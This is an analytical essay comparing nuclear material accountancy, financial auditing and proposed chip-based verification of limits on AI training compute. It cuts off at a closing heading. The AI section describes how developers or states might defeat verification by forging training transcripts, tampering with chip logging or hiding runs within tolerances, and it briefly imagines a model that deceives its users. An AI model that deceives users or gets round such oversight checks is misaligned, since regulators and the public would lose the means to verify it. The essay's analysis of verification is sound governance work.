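The first big discrepancy to become public was at a plant in Tokai that made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. By 1994, six years after it opened, its MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator said the powder had stuck to the inside of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled it. The operator had built a detector to measure this residue, but it was accurate only to about 15%, or 10 kg, so even if the operator was right, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The agency wanted the boxes cut open,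 but the operator refused until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, revealed the dispute. In May 1994 officials confirmed that the plutonium was dust in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). Lyman puts the cost of removing the old boxes, cleaning them out and installing new ones at $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

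The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have, an average of about one significant quantity a year over 25 years, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). In April the government cut the figure to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes and 29 kg to radioactive decay, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

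UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA agreed the operator had measured the waste badly, but "remains confident" that nobody had diverted any plutonium. That confidence may well have been justified. The 206 kg was the gap between a calculation about reactors and a measurement at the plant, and both can be wrong when no plutonium is missing. The remaining 59 kg is less than 1% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted. Ordinary error would produce a gap of about that size, but an undetected diversion of 59 kg would have left the same figure in the accounts.

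Plutonium did go missing from the process at THORP, a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain. A pipe there fed dissolved fuel into an accountancy tank, where staff measured how much plutonium was entering the plant. The pipe cracked in 2004 and broke completely in January 2005. By the time a camera inspection found the leak on 20 April 2005, 83,000 litres containing about 160 kg of plutonium had collected on the floor of a sealed cell, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. This was 20 significant quantities, and the pipe had been leaking for at least eight months.

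The plant's accountants were the first to notice a problem, in March, when their figures looked wrong while several safety instruments were malfunctioning. Lyman credits them for this, but points out that in 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for the plant, had described THORP's near-real-time accounting as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said its accounts were never meant to track material so quickly. Euratom aimed to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month and received some of the plant's data directly. Lyman found no sign that its inspectors had noticed anything before the operator did.

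### Watching what nobody can weigh

Because measurement alone could not safeguard Rokkasho, the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator added other checks. More than 50 experts from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission worked on the problem from 1988 to 1992.

The change closest to ordinary accountancy was to balance the books more often. In near-real-time accounting, the operator supplies figures continually, and at Rokkasho inspectors check the stock inside the process about every ten days. Only about 200 kg of plutonium passes through the plant in that time, so a 1% error is 2 kg. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of 6.5 kg, less than a significant quantity.

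This is too optimistic, because it leaves out the error in measuring what is inside the plant, which does not shrink when the period gets shorter. Staff cannot empty the equipment every ten days, so they estimate part of its contents from mathematical models, which the operator tested by building scale models of some equipment. Frequent balances are also much worse at detecting slow theft. Someone stealing 8 kg over a year would need to take only about 220 grams every ten days, far less than the error in each balance. If the errors in successive periods were independent, they would partly cancel, and inspectors could reliably detect a total loss of about 39 kg over the year. But a calibration fault that pushed every reading the same way would raise that threshold back towards 237 kg.

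Other checks track the plutonium's movements. Some use the same kinds of seals and cameras that inspectors leave at storage sites, a method inspectors call containment and surveillance. Ehinger and Johnson count about 70 camera systems at Rokkasho and more than 50 systems for measuring or monitoring. Sensors in the tanks record the level and density of the liquid, so inspectors can compare each transfer with the operator's declaration.

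Inspectors also checked the building before it opened, since radiation would later make much of it inaccessible. They traced important pipes, recorded the layout with a laser scanner and helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks. They found a serious fault in the tank used to measure incoming plutonium. Air bubbles were collecting under metal sleeves and distorting the pressure readings, and the operator had to cut the sleeves away at great cost. Inspectors could not check every feature, so they examined the most important ones fully and sampled the rest.

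Finally, inspectors watch the plant in person. Tokai had an inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever it was running. Despite all of Rokkasho's equipment, Ehinger and Johnson still consider well-trained inspectors on site the most valuable resource.

### Whether watching replaces measuring

The case for these checks is that a thief has to do more than stay within the measurement error. The plutonium has to leave a shielded cell by some route, and taking it may change the level in a tank or bring someone into view of a camera. A 1% error in the accounts doesn't hide any of this. THORP's leak is poor evidence against surveillance because the liquid never left its cell, but it is much better evidence of how slowly the accounts can reveal a loss.

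Lyman replies that the system depends on the good behaviour of the party it is supposed to catch. Members of the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards named "open and full cooperation" as the most important reason for their success, and a state that wanted a bomb would not offer it. Lyman also objects that the IAEA shares its laboratory at the plant with the operator. Ehinger and Johnson say the IAEA shares it with Japan's own inspectors, but they too worry that a state could help an operator cheat. They report that most of the monitoring systems originally had few safeguards against false data and that adding them later was expensive, and they recommend that each party have its own instruments wherever possible.

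Neither side can say how often the combined system would miss a diversion. Inspectors can calculate the miss rate for measurement, even when it is as high as 94%, but they have no formula for 70 cameras, a set of seals and an alert inspector. They cannot just multiply the separate miss rates, because a state working with the operator could plan to defeat several checks at once.

The checks almost certainly make diversion harder, and a state might well decide that a secret plant would be easier. They are less useful once something looks wrong. Under the IAEA's rules, a broken seal or a gap in the camera record does not prove that material was taken, and inspectors settle the question by remeasuring the material. They can reweigh cans in a storeroom, but for material in a running process they have to rely on the same measurements that were too imprecise before.

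## How financial auditors vouch for accounts they cannot check in full

A financial auditor can check a single item far more easily than an inspector at a plutonium plant can, because a payment either matches its invoice and the bank's record or it doesn't. But a large company makes millions of payments a year, too many for an auditor to check.

Early company auditors could read nearly all of a company's records. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors, and in a small firm they could compare each entry in the books with a receipt. As companies grew, auditors began to check some entries and assume that the others were similar. In an 1895 case about a failed bank, the English judge Nathaniel Lindley accepted this practice, provided that nothing had made the auditor suspicious.

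Auditors also came to rely on internal controls, the routines by which a company checks itself. A company might require two signatures on large payments, or forbid the person who orders goods from also paying for them. If an auditor tests such a routine and finds that staff follow it, the auditor has more reason to trust every entry that went through it, including the ones they never read.

Paperwork can be consistent and still false. In 1938 it emerged that the president of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Much of this was stock supposedly held in Canadian warehouses. The auditor, Price Waterhouse, had examined the documents but, as was normal at the time, had not inspected the stock. The American accounting profession soon told its members to watch companies count their stock and to ask customers directly what they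 owed.

### What an audit opinion promises

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1000* requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud.

A misstatement is material if it could affect investors' decisions. Under a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, the test is whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider the matter important. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, because a small misstatement can make a loss look like a profit or earn an executive a bonus.

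Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. The PCAOB's *AS 1001*, a standard that AS 1000 replaced, explained that auditors cannot offer absolute assurance because of the nature of their evidence and of fraud. The rules do not set a percentage for reasonable assurance, but textbook examples often allow a 5% risk of wrongly approving the accounts.

### How many entries to check

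Suppose that 1% of a company's payments are wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen payments are all correct is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. An auditor who checks 299 random payments and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is under 1%.

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives approximately the required sample size, 300 here, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The sample size is nearly the same for a company with 100,000 payments as for one with 100 million. But ruling out a lower error rate requires a larger sample: about 3,000 clean items for a rate of 0.1%.

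If the sample contains errors, the auditor scales them up. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, gives the example of an auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000, which suggests a total overstatement of $60,000. The auditor compares that figure with the "tolerable misstatement", the largest error this part of the accounts could contain without making the accounts as a whole materially wrong.

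Random sampling is unlikely to find a single enormous false entry. If a company has a million entries, a sample of 299 has a 0.03% chance of including any particular one. The standard therefore tells auditors to examine individually any item that could be material by itself. It also warns that a sample of recorded debts cannot reveal debts that the company left out. To find those, an auditor might check what payments made after the end of the year were for. Finding omitted debts is the accountant's version of the completeness problem. It is easier than finding secret reactors because an omitted debt usually leaves a record when someone pays it.

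The arithmetic also depends on auditors recognising an error when they see one. The PCAOB calls the danger that they won't "nonsampling risk" and notes that an auditor can check every item and still miss a material misstatement.

### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how much to test by dividing the risk of a wrong opinion into parts. The usual formula, which the American profession adopted in the early 1980s, is:

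audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk, or the miss rate, is the chance that the auditor would also miss it. The auditor can assess the first two but can change only detection risk, by doing more or better tests. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* keeps these concepts and the trade-off between them but does not require auditors to multiply percentages.

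Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 80%. If control risk is 50%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the auditor cannot rely on the controls at all, control risk is 100% and the acceptable detection risk halves to 6.25%. The last column below gives the sample size the auditor would need for each detection risk if sampling were the only test and the auditor wanted to rule out an error rate of 1%.

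| Inherent risk | Control risk | Acceptable detection risk | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 207 |
| 80% | 100% | 6.25% | 276 |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 299 |

The 5% target assumes that companies correct the errors their auditors find. Of 100 companies with an inherent risk of 80% and no reliable controls, 80 draft misstated accounts, and the auditors miss the errors in five. If the other 75 correct their accounts, all 100 receive clean reports, and five of those reports are wrong. If the 75 refuse and their auditors withhold approval, only 25 receive clean reports, and five of those, or 20%, are wrong.

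Multiplying the risks is reasonable for honest mistakes, but it fails against fraud for the same reason as at Rokkasho. Senior executives can bypass the controls and also forge the auditor's evidence, so the true risk may be far above 5%.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in 2001, when it was the seventh-largest company in America by reported revenue. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran. When Enron corrected its accounts, its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 fell by nearly $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the original accounts every year.

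Andersen had noticed some of the trouble. Its auditors proposed corrections of $51 million to the 1997 accounts, but Enron declined to make them. Enron reported a profit of $105 million that year, so the corrections would have removed almost half of it. Andersen approved the accounts anyway. Its chief executive later told Congress that the auditors had judged the $51 million immaterial because it was less than 8% of Enron's profit in a normal year.

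Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In early 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen stopped him from advising on the Enron audit.

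In June 2026, PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis returned to the case in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. He recounted the common criticism that Andersen's partners and local offices had become too independent for its headquarters to enforce standards, so knowing the right answer did not ensure that the firm would act on it. More testing would not have fixed this problem, and the audit risk model has no term for an auditor who finds a misstatement and lets it stand.

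Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and long since stopped auditing.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and who pays the auditor

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. The Act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made managers report on their company's controls over financial reporting, and auditors of larger companies now give a separate opinion on those controls. Until then, audit firms had largely policed themselves by reviewing one another. The Act replaced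 this system with the PCAOB, which writes standards, inspects audit firms and punishes violations. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for the auditors of AI companies.

Under the Act, companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than executives such as Fastow, hires the auditor and sets the fee. The auditor still loses income if the company goes elsewhere. The Gujarat experiment went further by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool. In American accounting, only the regulator, the PCAOB, is funded from a common pool. Public companies and stockbrokers pay it a compulsory fee, as CFO Dive explains, so no single audit client can threaten to withdraw its money.

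### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trustee accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. An auditor can check a bank balance without sampling or estimation by asking the bank.

The Financial Times reported in 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, went three years without directly asking a Singapore bank to confirm Wirecard's claim that it kept up to €1 billion there. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, which did not amount to verification. Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 those banks told EY the account documents were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

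EY described the affair as an elaborate fraud by several parties in different countries, meant to deceive investors and auditors. That is a partial defence, because a forger who can fake a bank statement may also fake a bank's reply. An auditor can guard against this by finding the bank's address independently and writing to the bank directly. The deception collapsed within days once the banks sent genuine replies. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and similar clients.

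The clean reports also made it harder for others to find the fraud. Journalists and investors had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years, and in 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded with a criminal complaint against two Financial Times reporters.

### When the client's own model sets the value

Auditors cannot confirm some figures with a bank. For example, a company that owns a private loan or an untraded stake in a business has to estimate what that asset is worth. Accountants call such an estimate "Level 3" when it depends heavily on inputs that cannot be observed in a market.

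Suppose an asset will pay $10 million a year forever. A common model values it by dividing the yearly payment by a discount rate, the return that investors would demand for the risk. The asset is worth about $143 million at a rate of 7%, $125 million at 8% and about $111 million at 9%. The highest and lowest values differ by about $32 million, more than six times a materiality threshold of $5 million, yet an auditor may be unable to show that any of the three rates is wrong.

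Auditors can test such a value by checking the company's method, data and assumptions, or by making their own estimate and comparing it with the company's. If the company sells the asset soon after the end of the year, they can use the sale price as evidence. Audit firms also employ valuation specialists, because an accountant may not know what return investors expect from a half-built power station.

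These tests can catch a wrong input or an implausible assumption, but they often can't narrow the range enough. Brant Christensen, Steven Glover and David Wood argued in 2012 that the uncertainty in some reported estimates is many times larger than materiality, and questioned whether auditors can give the usual level of assurance about them. Emily Griffith, Jacqueline Hammersley and Kathryn Kadous interviewed experienced auditors for a 2015 study and found that they tended to check the client's model piece by piece. The auditors seldom asked whether the estimate as a whole made sense, even though a model can pass every piecemeal check and still produce a wrong estimate.

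The quality of this work varies, however. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) shows that inspectors found serious faults in seven of the 13 KPMG audits whose work on investment securities they examined in 2023, in two of 11 in 2024, and in none of ten in 2025.

### What inspectors of auditors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Its most serious finding is that an auditor approved a company's accounts or controls without enough evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits with this deficiency at the six largest firms. The clients of the four largest, known as the Big Four, make up about 80% of the American stock market by value.

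| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms usually do worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) puts the rate across all inspected firms at 46% in 2023 and an estimated 39% in 2024.

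Accounts can be correct even when the audit was deficient. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, notes that only one of the 312 audits in the 2025 inspections led a company to correct its published accounts. But PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public statements and have no direct access to the company's books, so they often cannot tell whether a poorly supported figure is also false. More than one of the 312 audits may therefore have covered accounts that were wrong.

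The percentages also don't describe a typical audit, because inspectors choose most of the audits they inspect for apparent risk and review only parts of each. At KPMG in 2025, they chose 48 audits for risk and 12 at random, and a specialist team picked four more. All eight deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. Finding no deficient audits among the 12 random picks is still consistent with a deficiency rate of up to 22% across KPMG's audits.

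The sudden improvement at the Big Four has also raised suspicion. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer calculates that chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and he suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after the firms objected. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. EY had the steepest fall and the latest report, and Logothetis is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Kramer admits that he is speculating about a confidential process, and says ethics rules may have required Logothetis to stand aside.

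Kramer's calculation rules out luck, but it cannot show whether audits got better or inspections got softer. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its improvement. The board's acting chair had already said in 2025, before the new members took over, that the rates were falling again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The Big Four's combined rate was also only 12% in 2020, so 8% is less unusual than the recent trend suggests. A review of the same files by people outside the PCAOB could settle the question, but the law keeps most of the material confidential.

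In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a clause that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate dropped it. The SEC, which oversees the board, has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million. Disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the board planned to close its investor advocate's office. In November the board approved a five-year plan and a 2027 budget of $350 million, a further cut that still needs the SEC's approval, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

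### Michael Power and the production of comfort

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audit files mainly to confirm how the system works. He argues that inspectors can learn little from a handful of files about a firm that performs thousands of audits. His plan adds another layer of checking. A company's controls check its entries, an auditor checks the controls, the audit firm's quality system checks the auditor, and the PCAOB would mostly check the quality system.

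Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, criticised this kind of structure in *The Audit Society* (1997). He had watched auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, a trend that O'Neill later attacked. Auditors could not inspect everything that a hospital or a bank did, so they inspected its internal controls. Organisations responded by building controls that were easy to audit, with written procedures and a record of each step. An auditor could then confirm that the controls existed and ran as described while learning little about the work itself.

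Power thought that such an audit could become a ritual that mainly provides comfort. Outsiders can't directly observe an audit's quality, and they hear about it mostly when a company collapses. Even then, people tend to blame the particular auditor and demand more auditing, so failures seldom make people doubt auditing itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed five years after his book, fits this pattern closely because it responded to a failure of auditing by adding an audit of controls and a new inspector of auditors.

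The PCAOB's plan guards against this because inspectors would still open individual files, but other changes weaken this safeguard. The law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality system secret unless the firm fails to fix them within a year, although Logothetis promises that reports will not become less transparent. In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms must hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality systems (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

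Research on whether audits help gives Power mixed support. Michael Minnis found in 2011 that private American companies with audited accounts paid interest rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than similar companies without them. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after PCAOB inspections began. Both results show that audits and inspections make people more willing to rely on accounts. Power could accept this, because lenders and investors would behave the same way if they had merely been comforted.

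Evidence about what auditors do is harder to explain if auditing is pure ritual. Some countries long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, even though companies there sold shares in the United States. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in a client's controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

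The audit of controls, which is closest to what Power criticized, has a weaker record. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev compared small companies just above and just below the size at which the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on controls first applied. He found that the rules made reported profits more cautious but cost small companies more than they gained. Sarah Rice and David Weber looked at companies that later corrected their accounts and traced the errors to weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weakness while the accounts were still wrong, so in most cases investors relied on false figures without that warning.

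Andersen's collapse allowed researchers to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Its clients all had to hire new auditors at once, and regulators and journalists examined them unusually closely. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others. They concluded in 2023 that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered, by auditors or anyone else, and that about 10% of large listed American companies are committing fraud in a given year. The estimate assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, so if it missed some, the usual detection rate is even lower.

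## Counting chips and computation to verify limits on AI training

Inspectors could verify a limit on AI training by checking physical objects, as they did under the missile treaties, whereas accountants mostly inspect records. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which run together for weeks or months in buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. Researchers measure the computation that goes into a model, called compute, in arithmetic operations. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so governments that wanted to restrain AI development could agree to cap compute or to require approval for any training run above a set size.

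Some laws already use such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. But the developer works out the figure and reports it. Rival governments would want evidence that the developer doesn't control, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to produce it. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2022.)

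### Why inspectors would follow the chips

In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the necessary precision, and data-centre operators bought most of the chips. Each chip can carry a permanent serial number. A finished model, by contrast, is a file, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. Shavit points out that anyone who has the weights can copy them undetected and run the model on consumer hardware. Inspectors therefore have their best chance of verifying limits during training, while the developer still needs the chips.

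Finding the chips does not reveal what they are doing. A data centre training a medical model looks the same as one training a model to break into computers, because the two differ only in code and data. Shavit compares this to centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, but chip inspectors would need a record of what each chip had computed.

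### How Shavit's scheme would work

The scheme starts at the factory, where inspectors would watch the production lines. They would then follow each chip through packaging and sale, and enter its serial number in an international directory of owners. If chips disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible for them.

Software built into each chip would then record evidence of the chip's work. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split its weights across many. At random moments, the software would pause the chip, copy the weights it held and compute a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change at all. The developer would store the copy, while the fingerprint would stay on the chip or go to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in innocuous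 weights beforehand.

A fingerprint of one piece of a model is uninformative by itself, so the developer must also keep a record of every training run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. The same data and settings lead to almost the same weights each time, and even one piece of a model has an enormous number of possible values. Shavit therefore thinks it plausible that a developer would find it very hard to invent a false, innocent-looking transcript that ends in exactly the weights on the chip.

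The verifier picks chips at random from the directory and examines them in the data centre or at a neutral site. Inspectors confirm each chip's serial number, which shows that the owner has not secretly sold it, then read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The developer must produce a matching transcript for every fingerprint.

The verifier still has to check whether the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier chooses a few pairs of consecutive saved copies of the model. For each pair, it retrains the earlier copy on the listed data and checks whether the result is close to the later copy. The retraining runs on a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so inspectors never see the developer's data or weights. The same chips can then add up the compute, search the data for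 forbidden material or test the finished model.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip, so the calculation is similar to the one for sampling sealed cans of plutonium. If a share *q* of the chips were used for a forbidden training run, and a share *v* of those hold a snapshot of it, inspectors who check *n* random chips miss the run with probability (1 − *qv*)ⁿ.

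Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A developer who stops just past the limit leaves almost no snapshots from the forbidden part of the run, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit. To complete the second half in 30 days, the developer needs about 3,900 Nvidia H100 chips working at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one snapshot by the end. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip has a 3.7% chance of holding evidence. Inspectors who check 62 chips a month have a 90% chance of finding evidence on at least one.

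Inspectors have to check more chips when more exist, and fewer when the limit on training runs is higher. With 10 million chips and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations, they would have to check about 77,000 chips a year. If the limit were 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, about 6,000 would be enough. Allowing for faster chips, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a 10²⁵-operation run anywhere in the world. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

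### What the scheme takes for granted

The 10% miss rate in this calculation holds only if the evidence is sound. A state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, so Shavit relies on inspectors being able to see the damage left by tampering. Inspectors must also trust the built-in software, and a chipmaker could help its own government disable the logging. The chips can also be used for other work, such as climate modelling, which Shavit had no simple way to distinguish from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and a clean report would not cover them.

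The most serious weakness is that a developer might forge a transcript. Shavit adapted the retraining check from Proof of Learning, a 2021 method by Hengrui Jia and colleagues for showing who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool it. Chips also differ slightly in their arithmetic, so a retrained segment rarely matches the original exactly, and the verifier has to accept anything close enough. A forger can exploit that tolerance, much as a thief at Rokkasho could hide plutonium inside the measurement error. Governments could also spend far more on forgery than an academic attacker could. Shavit assumes that a violator might pay for a forbidden run twice over to conceal it.

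Later researchers have fixed parts of this. In 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud showed that a model briefly fits its latest training examples unusually well, so a verifier can check whether a saved copy shows this effect on the data that the transcript lists just before it. Together with their other checks, this test caught every known attack on Proof of Learning. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh dealt with the mismatch between chips by recording how the first chip rounded its results, which let a different type of chip repeat the training exactly. Their larger test model had 117 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models have.

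Catching every known attack is a weaker guarantee than proving that no attack can succeed. Cryptographers can prove this for some computations, but Shavit judged their methods far too slow for training large models.

### Baker's conditional optimism

Baker drew lessons for AI from the nuclear record, but only for training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips and for verification that relies partly on the chips themselves. Baker asked why governments had resisted nuclear inspections and whether the same objections would be harder to meet for AI. Baker concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would shrink to levels that governments had managed in nuclear arms control, meaning that some nuclear system had faced a similar or greater difficulty, and governments had adopted it anyway and it had worked.

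A chip treaty might force governments to give up some secrecy by revealing where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow accepted the same for their missile bases. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be no higher than what states accept for inspecting nuclear material.

For the technical preparation, engineers would have to develop chip-checking methods that protect secrets, resist tampering and cost an acceptable amount. The political preparation is to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that governments can extend quickly if they later want more. Baker notes that nuclear inspection grew this way, starting with research reactors and only later covering every nuclear facility in a country.

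This argument is stronger on politics than on engineering. Baker relies on Shavit for evidence that chip-based verification is technically feasible, but Shavit's scheme needs a forgery-proof transcript that did not yet exist. The technical preparation therefore includes solving the hardest part of the problem. The nuclear record is a good reason to think governments could tolerate the inspections if engineers succeed, but it does not make that success more likely. Baker also grants that governments give AI security a lower priority and would probably be willing to spend less on it.

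Baker and several co-authors returned to the subject in 2025 and proposed six largely independent ways to verify AI agreements. These methods included security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached from outside, and whistleblower programmes. Combining them would make a single forged transcript less damaging, since a violator would have to defeat several unrelated checks. But Baker and the co-authors acknowledged that many of the necessary technologies still had to be built and tested against determined attackers.

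### What a chip count leaves unmeasured

In 2026, Fujimoto and Benz, of an American government laboratory, drew a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. They argue that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent measurement that reveals a harmful outcome before it happens. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. They add that AI can change considerably in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

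Their objection weakens Baker's argument less than it first appears. A chip's serial number is as objective as a missile's length, and a count of operations can be too if the logs are reliable. But Fujimoto and Benz are right about what governments most want to know, which is what a model might do. Unlike missile inspectors, who counted the weapons their governments feared, chip inspectors would count only an input to training.

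Of two training runs that each use 10²⁵ operations, one could produce a reliable medical assistant and the other a model that deceives its users. Shavit's transcripts would help more than a count of operations alone, because the verifier could search the training data and test the finished model. Searching the data works for something the verifier can specify in advance, such as code for attacking computers. A harmful tendency that the developer never intended may not be visible in the data, so the verifier would have to test the model for it.

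### A fixed limit permits more every year

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute becomes eight times as effective every two years. The table applies this rate to a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations and a world with 10 million chips.

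| Years after the treaty | What the original limit is worth in the first year's methods | Limit needed to hold capability steady | Chips to inspect each year under the lowered limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | about 6,000 |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | about 48,000 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | about 385,000 |

If governments leave the limit unchanged, a legal run after four years could produce a model that would have required 64 times the permitted computation at the start. If they lower the limit to keep pace, inspectors have to search for much smaller runs and check 64 times as many chips. Even that increase assumes the world acquires no more chips and chips get no faster.

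The rate of progress is uncertain. In the 2024 estimate, the 95% range for how long the computation needed takes to halve is 5 to 14 months, so the reduction after four years could be anywhere from about 11-fold to nearly 800-fold. The data ended in 2023 and measured text prediction, which is only loosely related to the abilities that worry governments. A later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which combined many tests of ability, gave a higher rate.

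Baker recommends updating any threshold as methods improve. The parties would then have to agree repeatedly on how fast methods were improving, and companies keep much of the evidence secret.

### Chips outside the directory

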